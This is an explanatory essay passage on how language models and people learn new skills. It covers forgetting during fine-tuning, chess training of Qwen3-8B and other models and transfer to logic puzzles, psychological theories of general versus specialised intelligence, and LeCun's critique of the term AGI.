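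Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model to follow precise instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and tested it on the tasks it had not practised. Imitation again caused more forgetting. Reducing its learning rate to a tenth protected the old skills better, but the models then did worse on the new task, even with ten passes through the examples instead of two. The models forgot much less when they wrote new examples at the start of each pass and imitated the correct ones.

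Harmon and colleagues found similar patterns of forgetting after imitation and reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with these results. But they compared finished models whose developers had used different data and different amounts of training. The other two comparisons used the same starting models and new tasks for both methods, so they are better evidence about the methods themselves. Harmon and colleagues' comparison better reflects what happens in practice, where other differences between models may hide the advantage of reinforcement learning. None of these studies measured forgetting in the largest commercial models.

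### Why a broad model can be hard to teach

A language model learns a very wide range of skills together during its first stage of training. Text about chess, Spanish and cooking is mixed throughout, so the model keeps practising old skills while it learns new ones. If a developer later trains it on Polish alone, the new examples do nothing to correct any damage to its knowledge of cooking. We can therefore infer very little from the model's breadth about how well it would keep its existing skills while learning another.

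Long training on mixed data can also make a model more fragile. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of the model OLMo-1B saved at different points in its training. A copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was initially better than one trained on 2.3 trillion. But after both had the same kind of training to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3 percent worse on a test of that skill and about 2 percent worse on some other tests.

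To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added random changes of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more harm both these changes and fine-tuning did. Smaller changes would do less harm, but they could also prevent the model from learning the new skill. Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may appear later or be less serious in larger models.

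Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, and these models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese too. In the largest of the three, with 27 million weights, mixing the languages only delayed this loss of plasticity. Vietnamese became harder to learn than at the first test after 475 billion tokens of mixed training, compared with 320 billion when the model trained on one language at a time.

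A broad model can still be easy to teach, because its existing skills may help it learn new ones. Chen and colleagues easily taught Llama-3.1-8B new tasks by reinforcement learning, and the model kept its older skills. But breadth does not guarantee this result, so developers have to test for it.

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and put new information or instructions in the model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), these methods adapt quickly to each new stage but do worse on later tasks. In prompt tuning, a related method, training adjusts only a set of numbers placed before the prompt. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports that prompt tuning can rival ordinary fine-tuning in some settings, but that developers can't combine the sets of numbers for different tasks without more training. A model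 with one set for chess and another for Polish might therefore be unable to explain a chess opening in Polish, which the woman could do as soon as she knew the words.

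## What happens when a language model is taught chess?

Researchers can copy a language model that plays chess badly, train the copy on chess, and compare its other skills with the original's. This experiment, which would be impossible with the woman, tests whether learning chess damages the model's language and whether it helps with anything else.

### How well language models play

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 language models play more than 800 games. On each turn, a model received a written description of the position, usually with a list of the legal moves. It forfeited the game if it repeatedly failed to reply with a legal move.

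No model beat Maia-1100, which won all 44 of its games. Maia-1100 is a program that imitates amateur players and is about as strong as the average player on the website Lichess. Some models ranked below a player that chose legal moves at random. The random player won 91 games, 87 of them by forfeit, so many of these losses came from breaking the rules or not following the required answer format rather than from poor strategy.

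Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones play much better. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rates its chess-trained language model, Queen, at 2697 on a scale tied to Lichess ratings, on which the median grandmaster has 2822. The paper also gives Queen an expected win rate of 97.4 percent against "Sol" (presumably OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and 94.6 percent against a Gemini model from Google. Under the usual rating formula, this implies ratings of about 2070 for Sol and 2200 for Gemini. Maia-1100 has a Lichess rating of about 1600, so Sol should score about 94 percent against it.

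These ratings are rough, because each model played only 32 games. *CHSM8* (2026) rates Queen at 2354 after 200 games, 343 points lower than its rating here. Even if the ratings of Sol and Gemini are also 343 points too high, both models would still be stronger than Maia-1100. The finding that language models cannot beat an average amateur is therefore very probably out of date.

Other recent comparisons are less useful for this purpose because they rate models only against each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares language models at ten games, including chess, and rates the weakest at 0. *Game Arena* (2026) compares ten models from February 2026 and finds that the stronger ones pull ahead mainly after the opening.

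### Training Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, was one of the weakest players in ChessArena. Liu and colleagues trained it in three stages.

1. It learned from about 12,300 examples of chess text, including discussions of rules and tactics.
2. It imitated about 21,000 worked answers by stronger language models. Each answer analysed a position and chose a move. Liu and colleagues kept an answer only if Stockfish, a very strong chess program, ranked the move among the three best.
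3. It practised on 56,000 positions by reinforcement learning. An answer earned 0.1 points for the right format, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of the three best moves.

The table compares the model before and after all three stages.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: rating within ChessArena | 1335 | 1776 |
| Chess: chose one of the three best moves from a list of legal ones | 13.4% | 40.2% |
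| Chess: gave a legal move without a list | 9.8% | 87.6% |
| Chess: solved a puzzle | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| Coding: LiveCodeBench | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Coding: BigCodeBench | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| Coding: CruxEval | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| Mathematics: AIME 2025 | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| Logic: ZebraLogic | 25.9 | 48.0 |
| Reading: DROP | 85.2 | 83.6 |

The model clearly improved at chess. It had started no better than chance, since choosing at random finds one of the three best moves 14.8 percent of the time. Its new rating is uncertain because it comes from only 16 games, and it is not comparable with a human rating, since Maia-1100 is rated 2220 on the same scale. The model still depended on the list of legal moves. In another 16 games without the list, it lost nine, all by forfeit.

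### Did chess damage its language?

The closest thing to a language test was DROP, a set of questions about English passages. Many of the questions also require counting or arithmetic. The model's score fell by 1.6 points, a small loss that could be partly due to chance. The other tests also required it to understand written questions, so it had not forgotten English.

Liu and colleagues did not report tests of conversation, grammar, translation or any language besides English. The model could have become worse at translation or Polish without any effect on these scores. Their results are good evidence that the model did not collapse as BERT did after learning arithmetic, but weak evidence that chess didn't do any harm to its language abilities.

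Most of the measured harm came from imitation. The score on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what code does, fell from 73.3 to 68.0 after the first two stages, then rose to 72.3 after reinforcement learning. The reading score also fell and partly recovered. This fits the earlier evidence that imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but it isn't a direct comparison because one method followed the other.

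Much heavier training on chess could do more damage. ChessLLM learned from 20 billion tokens of chess games and reached a rating of 1788. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn that this kind of training can reduce a model's replies to fragments of chess notation. Queen is much stronger than ChessLLM and can still explain its moves in English, so strong chess play doesn't rule out language ability. But explaining chess moves is a narrow use of language, and a model could still do it well after losing many other abilities.

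### Why some models stop improving

Hwang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three language models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on positions from chess puzzles. In one version, a model earned a reward only for the best move, and two of the three models learned almost nothing. In another, a separate chess network estimated the chance of winning after each move, so a model earned partial credit for a decent move. This generally worked better, but all the models levelled off after reaching about 25 to 30 percent of puzzles solved. Hwang and colleagues estimate that human experts solve 60 to 80 percent.

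One possible reason was that the models didn't know how to reason about a position. To test this, Hwang and colleagues first had two of them imitate 1,000 worked solutions by o3, an OpenAI model that is good at chess puzzles. Both then wrote fuller analyses but levelled off at about the same point, and one did worse than before.

Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models knew too little about chess. None of the original models ever gave the correct resulting position when shown a starting position and up to five moves. When asked which of two moves was better, the best model was right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Hwang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model can already do. On this view, it works well for mathematics because the first stage of training includes so much mathematics, but that stage includes little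 chess.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. The first test is very strict, since one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong, but the second test supports the same conclusion. If the explanation is right, a model that learned much more about chess *before* reinforcement learning should reach a higher level.

### When the reasoning does not match the move

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) tried something close to this in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the same family as two of those that had levelled off. They trained their best version on 120 million tokens of examples, mostly about chess, before applying reinforcement learning. It then outscored gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, on several chess tests. They used different tests from Hwang and colleagues, so we can't say how far it passed the earlier limit.

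Their main question was how the choice of examples affects the result. They compared two kinds:

- **Best Move** examples give a position and the best move, with no explanation.
- **Best Line** examples give the best sequence of four to six moves, counting both players' moves, and how much the position improves as a result.

After reinforcement learning, the Best Move and Best Line models played about equally well. But the Best Move models often wrote reasoning that was inconsistent with the move they chose, such as arguing for a rook move and then playing a bishop move. The Best Line models' reasoning matched their moves, and their training was more stable. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that whole sequences of moves teach a model how positions change and what they are worth, which it can then use in its reasoning.

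A model's skill at chess therefore need not come from its written reasoning. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also created examples that described a search through possible moves in ordinary sentences. Training on these alone made the model worse, perhaps because they contained a lot of repetitive wording and relatively few moves. Practice in writing long analyses is different from practice in finding good moves, though chess training often combines them.

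### Did chess make it better at logic?

Liu and colleagues claim that chess training helped Qwen3-8B with coding, mathematics and logic, but their results give little support for the coding and mathematics claims. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, did not change. Its score on AIME, a mathematics test with only 30 problems, rose by 0.7 points, which is about a fifth of a problem. They also found that adding chess to a mix of mathematics and coding raised the LiveCodeBench score from 28.2 to 30.5. If that test had 131 problems, as the scores suggest, the model solved just three more.

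The gain in logic is much larger. After chess training, the model solved 55 percent of medium-sized ZebraLogic puzzles, up from 12 percent. A typical puzzle describes a row of houses whose residents have different names, jobs and pets, and the solver uses clues to work out who lives where.

Chess might have taught the model something useful for these puzzles, such as ruling out options that break a rule, but the gain could also come from practice in writing long step-by-step answers. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the original model went through the clues quickly and gave an answer that contradicted some of them, while the chess-trained model worked in numbered steps and checked its answer against every clue. This habit would help with almost any puzzle, and the model could have picked it up from the stronger models it imitated. Qwen3-8B's built-in mode for long reasoning was also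 switched off during the tests, which left more room for such a habit to help.

Liu and colleagues ran some further experiments that help to separate these explanations.

| Training | ZebraLogic score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 25.9 |
| Chess by imitation | 30.4 |
| Chess by imitation, then chess by reinforcement learning | 48.0 |
| Chess by imitation, then mathematics by reinforcement learning | 42.4 |
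| Mathematics by reinforcement learning only | 28.0 |

After the imitation stage, reinforcement learning on chess added 17.6 points and reinforcement learning on mathematics added 12. Mathematics therefore produced about two thirds of the gain that chess did, with no more chess training and far fewer problems. Without the imitation stage, training on mathematics added only about 2 points, so something in that stage must have mattered. But the stage both taught chess and gave the model thousands of analyses by stronger models to copy, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

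A better control would give a second copy of Qwen3-8B the same amount of training, in the same format, on a task other than chess, such as planning delivery routes through a town. The same stronger models would write as many worked answers as they did for chess, of about the same length, and a program would keep only those that chose one of the three best routes. Reinforcement learning would then use as many problems as it did for chess, with the same points for format, a permitted route and a good route.

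If the route planner also scored about 48 on ZebraLogic, there would be no reason to credit chess in particular. If it scored 35, chess would have added about 13 points more than route planning did. Researchers should repeat the training several times, because a single run can score well by chance. They should also try more than one control task, because route planning might be unusually good or bad practice for logic.

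They could also train a third copy on chess moves without written analysis, as in the Best Move examples. If chess knowledge itself helps, some of the gain should remain. All the copies should take the same tests of conversation, grammar and translation before and after training, which would show much more clearly whether the training damages those abilities.

One result gives reason to doubt that chess skill transfers very far. *CHSM8* reports that C1-4B, a language model that learned to solve chess problems, drew 12 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and won none. The paper puts the model's rating at about 1110 and notes that its training did not include whole games. Since practice with chess problems was not enough to make this model play chess well, we should be cautious about claims that learning chess makes a model good at logic.

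The findings for people are similar so far. Chess lessons did no obvious harm to children's other schoolwork, and most of the apparent benefit disappeared when the comparison group did another new activity. Qwen3-8B's gain in logic might remain in a comparison of that kind, but we cannot tell from Liu and colleagues' experiments.

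## Does one general ability produce human breadth, or many specialised ones?

The woman had to learn chess, Spanish and cooking separately, but she may have used the same general ability each time, or many specialised abilities, such as those for language, planning and judging when food is cooked. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century, and much of the argument concerns the g factor.

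### From school marks to the g factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed unrelated. Spearman (1904) attributed this to "general intelligence" in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. The table gives his correlations for four of six subjects. A correlation of 1 means that marks in two subjects rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they show no tendency to do so.

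| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| **French** | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| **Mathematics** | 0.70 | 0.67 | | 0.51 |
| **Music** | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | |
| **Loading on g** | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

All the correlations are positive, and later researchers have found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests. Factor analysis summarises such a table. In its simplest form, it gives each subject one number, called its loading, chosen so that the product of any two subjects' loadings is as close as possible to the correlation between them. For French and music, 0.88 × 0.65 is 0.57, which matches the table. For mathematics and music, 0.75 × 0.65 is 0.49, slightly less than the actual correlation of 0.51.

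The g factor is the hypothetical quantity that would produce these numbers if it were the only thing the subjects had in common. A subject's loading is its correlation with g, and the square of the loading is the share of the differences in marks that g accounts for. That share is about 92 percent for classics and 42 percent for music. Across a modern set of tests, g typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people.

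A single factor rarely fits a large set of tests this well. When a group of Scots took a standard IQ test, their scores for vocabulary and general knowledge correlated at 0.72, higher than the 0.66 implied by the two tests' loadings on g. Scores for copying patterns with blocks and doing simple jigsaws correlated at 0.58, while their loadings implied 0.39. The tests in each of these pairs must have something in common besides g.

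The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) hierarchy arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as knowing what words mean. The middle layer groups these into fewer broad abilities, including acquired knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, visual processing and speed. Of the three psychologists the hierarchy is named after, Carroll put general ability (g) at the top, while Cattell and Horn preferred to leave it out. Hendrycks and colleagues based the ten areas in their definition of AGI on this hierarchy.

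### What the g factor does not show

The g factor describes differences between people. If all the members of a chess club scored the same as each other on every test, there would be no correlations and no g factor, but each member could still play chess, speak a language and cook. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* also distinguishes g, which is a feature of a population, from how general any one member is.

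A strong g factor also doesn't show that each person has a single general ability. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare two ways in which one number can summarise many. Several thermometers give similar readings because the temperature affects all of them. An economic index also summarises many measurements, but it doesn't cause any of them. Researchers have suggested that g reflects a common cause, such as brain size, mental speed or working memory, but they haven't agreed on which. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares g to horsepower, which is a useful measure of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves.

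One alternative is that different tests use some of the same mental processes. Suppose two tests each depend equally on ten unrelated processes and share five of them. Their scores will have a correlation of 0.5, even though nobody has a general ability. Godfrey Thomson and Edward Thorndike proposed explanations of this kind in the early twentieth century. Thorndike's theory of identical elements had already explained transfer in much the same way.

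Critics object that brain damage sometimes causes very specific problems, whereas losing a widely shared process should cause general ones. They also point out that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, though the two tasks seem to have a lot in common. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are reliable, and think some overlap between tests is unavoidable.

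### How separate abilities could improve together

Abilities could also become correlated because they help one another grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed this explanation, called mutualism, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clear water also tend to have more plants and more kinds of fish, a factor analysis might find a "g factor" for lakes. This could happen without one hidden property that makes a lake good, because each part of the lake could be helping the others.

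In their model, an ability grows at the rate

dx_i/dt = a_i × x_i × (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i × Σ M_ij × x_j × x_i/K_i, summed over every other ability j.

Here x_i is the current level of ability i, and a_i sets how fast it grows. K_i is the level it would reach without help from the others, which depends on a person's genes and surroundings. M_ij is how strongly ability j helps ability i. The first part of the formula slows growth as x_i approaches K_i, and the second part adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when x_i equals K_i plus the sum of M_ij × x_j over the other abilities.

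In a made-up example with two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, M is 0.5 in both directions, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus half the final level of the other.

| | Vocabulary limit | Reasoning limit | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Child 2 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Child 3 | 30 | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| Child 4 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

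The limits are uncorrelated, so a child with a high limit for vocabulary is no more likely than other children to have a high limit for reasoning. But the final levels have a correlation of 0.8. A psychologist who tested these children as adults would find a strong g factor, even though no general ability contributed to their development.

The help doesn't have to be as strong as in this example. With many abilities, weak links between some of them are enough, and a few links can even be harmful. Van der Maas and colleagues mention chess as a possible case of harm, because becoming an expert may leave too little time to specialise in anything else. Mutualism is therefore compatible with the finding that far transfer is usually small or absent. If every ability helps every other equally, the model produces exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, so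 no amount of testing at one point in time could tell the two apart.

In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 24 on vocabulary and visual reasoning puzzles, then retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who scored higher on one test at the start improved more on the other.

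The mutualism model fitted this pattern better than two alternatives, even after Kievit and colleagues allowed for its greater complexity. One alternative was that a single general ability raised both scores. The other was Cattell's theory that people use reasoning to acquire knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't improve reasoning. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same mutual benefit in 227 children aged six to eight.

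These studies used only two kinds of test. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people larger vocabularies, so something else could have caused both the good vocabularies and the later gains in reasoning. Mutual help between skills also doesn't explain every correlation. In *Longitudinal development of language and fine motor skills is correlated, but not coupled*, Deserno, Fuhrmann and colleagues (2022) found that the two skills improved together in young children with and without developmental delays, but neither seemed to speed up the other, so a common cause is more likely in that case.

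### The case for specialised abilities

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea of specialised mental systems its modern form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine typical features of what he called a module. For example, it works fast and automatically, deals with a limited subject and, most importantly, can't use knowledge held elsewhere in the mind. In one famous illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because arrowheads point inwards on one and outwards on the other. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the system that judges their length seems unable to use that knowledge.

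Fodor thought that perception and language depended on modules, but that reasoning and decision-making did not. At the chess club, the woman can't help hearing her opponent's remark as English, but when she chooses her next move she can use anything she knows, including that he has a train to catch. Speech perception may be less isolated from other knowledge than Fodor thought. If a cough hides the sound just before "eel" in a sentence, people hear "wheel" when the sentence ends with "axle" and "peel" when it ends with "orange".

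Cosmides and Tooby go much further than Fodor. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they argue that evolution gave people many specialised systems, including ones for grammar, friendship, navigation and avoiding bad food. Their main argument is that a method that applies to every subject can't contain information about any particular one. The rules of logic work equally well for medicine and baccarat, so nobody can learn from them what to expect in either. A learner who relied only on such rules would have to consider far too many possibilities.

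A specialised system can start with useful assumptions. Someone who feels sick after dinner tends to suspect the food, especially if it was unfamiliar, rather than the chair she sat on. An assumption that helps with one problem can be useless for another, as when someone assumes that an onion has plans because a chess opponent does. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that adding specialised systems makes a mind more flexible. They credit the same idea to the psychologist William James, who thought that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, not fewer.

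They also point to people who lack one ability but have others. Most three-year-olds shown a picture of a boy looking at one of four sweets say he wants that one. Cosmides and Tooby report that some autistic people with a normal IQ can tell which sweet he is looking at but can only guess which he wants. Adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, show roughly the opposite pattern. They are good at working out what other people think but struggle with simple spatial tasks. Many autistic people have no trouble with questions like the one about the sweets, but the contrast is still hard to explain if all thinking depends on one ability.

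The argument that a learner needs some assumptions is convincing, and Pinker's comparison of children with a language model suggests that children may start with helpful ones. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from about half a trillion words, or roughly 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. Children also see and talk to people, which must help. But people don't need to be born with all their specialised knowledge. Chess masters, for example, learn all of the thousands of groups of pieces they recognise.

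Pinker also objects to the idea of general intelligence itself. He defines intelligence as the use of information to reach a goal in some environment, so there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments. He sees no reason to care whether the best automatic driver would also make a good babysitter. This is a good argument against a power to solve any problem, but a weaker one against human generality, which requires no such power.

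### Why Gardner's theory is weaker

The psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences is probably the best-known version of the specialist view. He distinguishes eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily, musical, naturalistic, one for understanding other people and one for understanding oneself. He has claimed they are largely independent. If so, a person's skill with words should only weakly predict how well they reason.

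The evidence is mostly against Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (Waterhouse, 2023) describes a study in which Visser and colleagues gave 200 people tests of all eight intelligences. Most of the scores were correlated. Gardner replied that the tests relied too heavily on language and logic, but he has not produced standard tests of his own. Another study gave 294 children tasks designed to assess Gardner's intelligences, and a single factor summarised their scores. This factor was separate from the one for a conventional set of ability tests, so the tasks may have measured something different from those tests, but they did not measure several independent things. Waterhouse also mentions one analysis that did find separate linguistic, logical and spatial abilities.

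Waterhouse adds that nobody has shown that each intelligence has its own brain network. Defenders of the theory disagree, and *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* cites reviews that matched more than 500 studies of brain function to the eight intelligences. But sorting studies into eight groups does not show that there are eight intelligences, or that they work independently. Music and arithmetic could produce different patterns of brain activity even if both depended heavily on working memory.

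The failure of Gardner's theory doesn't refute Fodor's or Cosmides and Tooby's, because only Gardner's requires abilities to be nearly uncorrelated. Separate abilities can produce strongly correlated scores, as the example of the four children shows.

### The case for a general ability

Some of the best evidence for a general ability comes from skills that are too new to have evolved. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time very few people could read. Algebra is even newer. Neither skill has been widespread long enough for humans to evolve a specialised system for it, but most children can learn both at school.

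Reading also weakens the argument for specialised systems based on selective impairments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists dyslexia, which impairs reading and writing, among the problems that can occur in people whose other abilities are normal. Nobody has an evolved system for reading, so a selective problem with one skill does not show that the skill has its own evolved system. The same applies to the problem with the sweets, though understanding other people is a much older skill than reading and so more likely to have its own system.

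Many different tasks also seem to need the same few abilities. The woman needs working memory to compare two chess moves, follow a long sentence in Spanish or keep track of three pans. Van der Maas and colleagues think working memory could affect so many other abilities that its correlation with g is close to 1, even if g is only a summary.

The lack of far transfer doesn't count against a general ability, because a person could use the same working memory for everything without being able to enlarge it by practice. For example, the student who learned to remember 79 digits could still remember only about six letters.

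Other animals have g factors too. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks influences single factor explanations of general cognitive processes* lists reports of them in primates, mice, dogs and some birds, and notes that a single factor typically accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in such studies. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) add pigeons to the list in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

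These results suggest that correlations between mental abilities don't depend on language or schooling. But the common factor may not have the same cause in every species, since animals may solve most of the tests by simple association where people would look for a rule. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* rightly treats the common factor it finds in dogs as only a statistical construct until further tests show that it can be called g.

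The animal results are also evidence against the view that g explains human breadth. According to *A Modular Mind*, a general factor accounts for 23 to 44 percent of the variation among mice and about 40 percent among people. If the size of the g factor determined breadth, some groups of mice should be about as broad as we are. Mice can't learn chess or Spanish, so the difference must lie in what members of each species share, which studies of differences within a species leave out.

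Comparisons between species are more relevant, because they can show whether a species that is good at one kind of problem also tends to be good at others. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* cites an analysis that found this pattern across several groups of primates, but warns that the pattern could be misleading. For example, species that are calmer around people might do better on every test, whatever their abilities.

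### Specialised parts in new combinations

A third possibility is that people have many specialised abilities but can combine them for purposes those abilities did not evolve for. To read a recipe, the woman has to recognise small shapes, connect them with words, understand the sentence and remember it while she finds the salt. She could do something like each of these before she learned to read. In people who can read, a small area on the left side of the visual cortex responds strongly to written words. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has proposed that reading takes over brain tissue that evolved for recognising other things.

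Despite their emphasis on specialised systems, Cosmides and Tooby offer an explanation of this kind for what they call improvisational intelligence. They describe hunters in southern Africa who poison their arrows with the larvae of a particular beetle. Humans could not have evolved an instinct for this, because the beetle is local, only the larvae are poisonous, and most people have never hunted with arrows. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that the hunters combine specialised knowledge about animals, tools and prey, helped by other systems that track when and where each piece of information is true. The woman needs something similar to remember that the rule about bishops moving diagonally applies only in chess.

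This mixed view is too easy to defend unless its supporters say in advance which parts a new skill will use. Otherwise, they can credit any skill to some combination of parts. The table shows where the mixed view differs from simple versions of the other two views.

| | One general ability | Separate specialists | Specialists in new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brain damage** | Harms all kinds of thinking | Harms one ability and spares the rest | Harms every skill that uses the damaged part, whether few or many |
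| **Development** | Abilities improve together, but none speeds up another | Abilities improve independently | Abilities that work together speed up each other's growth |
| **A completely new task** | Difficulty depends on how complex the task is, not on its subject | People can learn it only if it closely resembles a task that a specialist evolved for | People can learn it, and learn faster if their existing abilities suit it |

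The mixed view fits the current evidence best. If one ability did everything, it would be hard to explain why some problems affect only certain skills. Algebra is also hard to explain unless specialised abilities can be put to new uses. The results for vocabulary and reasoning also favour the mixed view, although they come from only two kinds of test. But if most skills turned out to rely heavily on working memory and a few other shared parts, the mixed view would differ little in practice from the general-ability view.

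The prediction about new tasks would be the most useful one to test. Researchers could invent two games with identical rules, one about friendships between people and the other about links between coloured shapes. If beginners learned both equally fast, that would support a general ability. If they learned the friendship game faster, the cause could be specialised abilities or a lifetime of practice at thinking about people. To tell which, researchers would need to test very young children, or find a subject that evolution might have prepared people for but that the participants had never encountered.

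If the mixed view is right, some skills will be hard for people to learn simply because no combination of human abilities suits those skills well. Reading is possible because letters are shapes that human eyes can easily tell apart. Most of us would probably never learn to read a writing system that used smells instead.

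## Are people too specialised to count as general?

People might find a writing system based on smells harder than dogs would, if dogs could learn to read. Yann LeCun thinks people have so many limits of this kind that it is a mistake to call human intelligence general. He told an audience at Columbia University that humans are "highly specialized" (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). In a talk in Paris, he said that this makes "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

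He makes the case most fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in 2026. If they are right, a machine could match people at everything and still not be general.

### Evolution, chess and blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but it is much easier to make a machine play chess than to make one walk, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. They conclude that people adapt extremely well to the kinds of task they evolved for, and badly to many others.

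The paradox does show that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a machine. But an ability's origin doesn't determine what people can use it for. People can learn algebra, so either algebra counts as one of the tasks they evolved for, which makes the range of those tasks very wide, or they can learn things outside that range.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player ever. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can now play far better. LeCun has explained that computers play better because they search through a huge number of possible moves, which people have neither the speed nor the memory to do.

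The chess argument is about how well people play, not how many different things they can do. A club chess player can do more kinds of things than Stockfish, even though it would beat her. But Goldfeder and colleagues are right that claims about human breadth assume a fairly modest standard of skill. If being able to play chess meant playing as well as the best computer, no person could do it.

Those who consider people too specialised also accuse their opponents of arguing in a circle, by defining generality in human terms and then presenting people as the best example of it. Some definitions of AGI come close to this. But we can also compare people and mice on tasks from the lives of both. People can learn to find food in a maze, but mice can't learn algebra, so the result doesn't depend on choosing only human tasks.

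LeCun claims that we feel general because we never notice the problems we can't imagine. In an older interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he gives the example of a gas. We can measure its temperature and pressure, but we learn almost nothing from them about where each molecule is and how fast it is moving. He suggests that those movements could have a strong pattern that our brains are not wired to perceive.

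There could be patterns that people wouldn't notice, but our not noticing them is no evidence that they exist. People can also discover some of their blind spots. Nobody can hear the high-pitched calls that bats use to find their way, but scientists worked out what the bats were doing and built instruments to record the calls.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An AI system would have SAI if it could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure SAI by how quickly the system learns.

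They think a good definition should describe something possible, be consistent and allow people to measure progress. In their view, existing definitions fail at least one of these tests.

| Definition | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Inconsistent, because human abilities are not truly general |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Impossible, because no finite system could do well in every environment a computer can simulate |
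| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not measurable, because there are always more tasks to test |

SAI has some of the same problems. To check that a system can learn to beat people at *any* human task, researchers would need to test it on a great many tasks, and people keep inventing more. Measuring how fast a system learns is not enough either, because it might learn quickly only within one family of tasks.

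The definition also depends on which non-human tasks are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues leave this open, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possible standards, and say their argument doesn't depend on the choice. Even if they are right, the choice affects their measure, because people who disagree about what is useful would set different tests.

Despite its name, SAI demands more generality than many definitions of AGI. A system that met it would be at least as adaptable as people across everything people do, so it would qualify as AGI if AGI means a system that could learn any intellectual task a human can.

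The proposal is more distinctive in its advice about how to build such systems. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a specialised system will usually beat a broad one with the same resources. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and say the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They also argue that a system that divided its energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.

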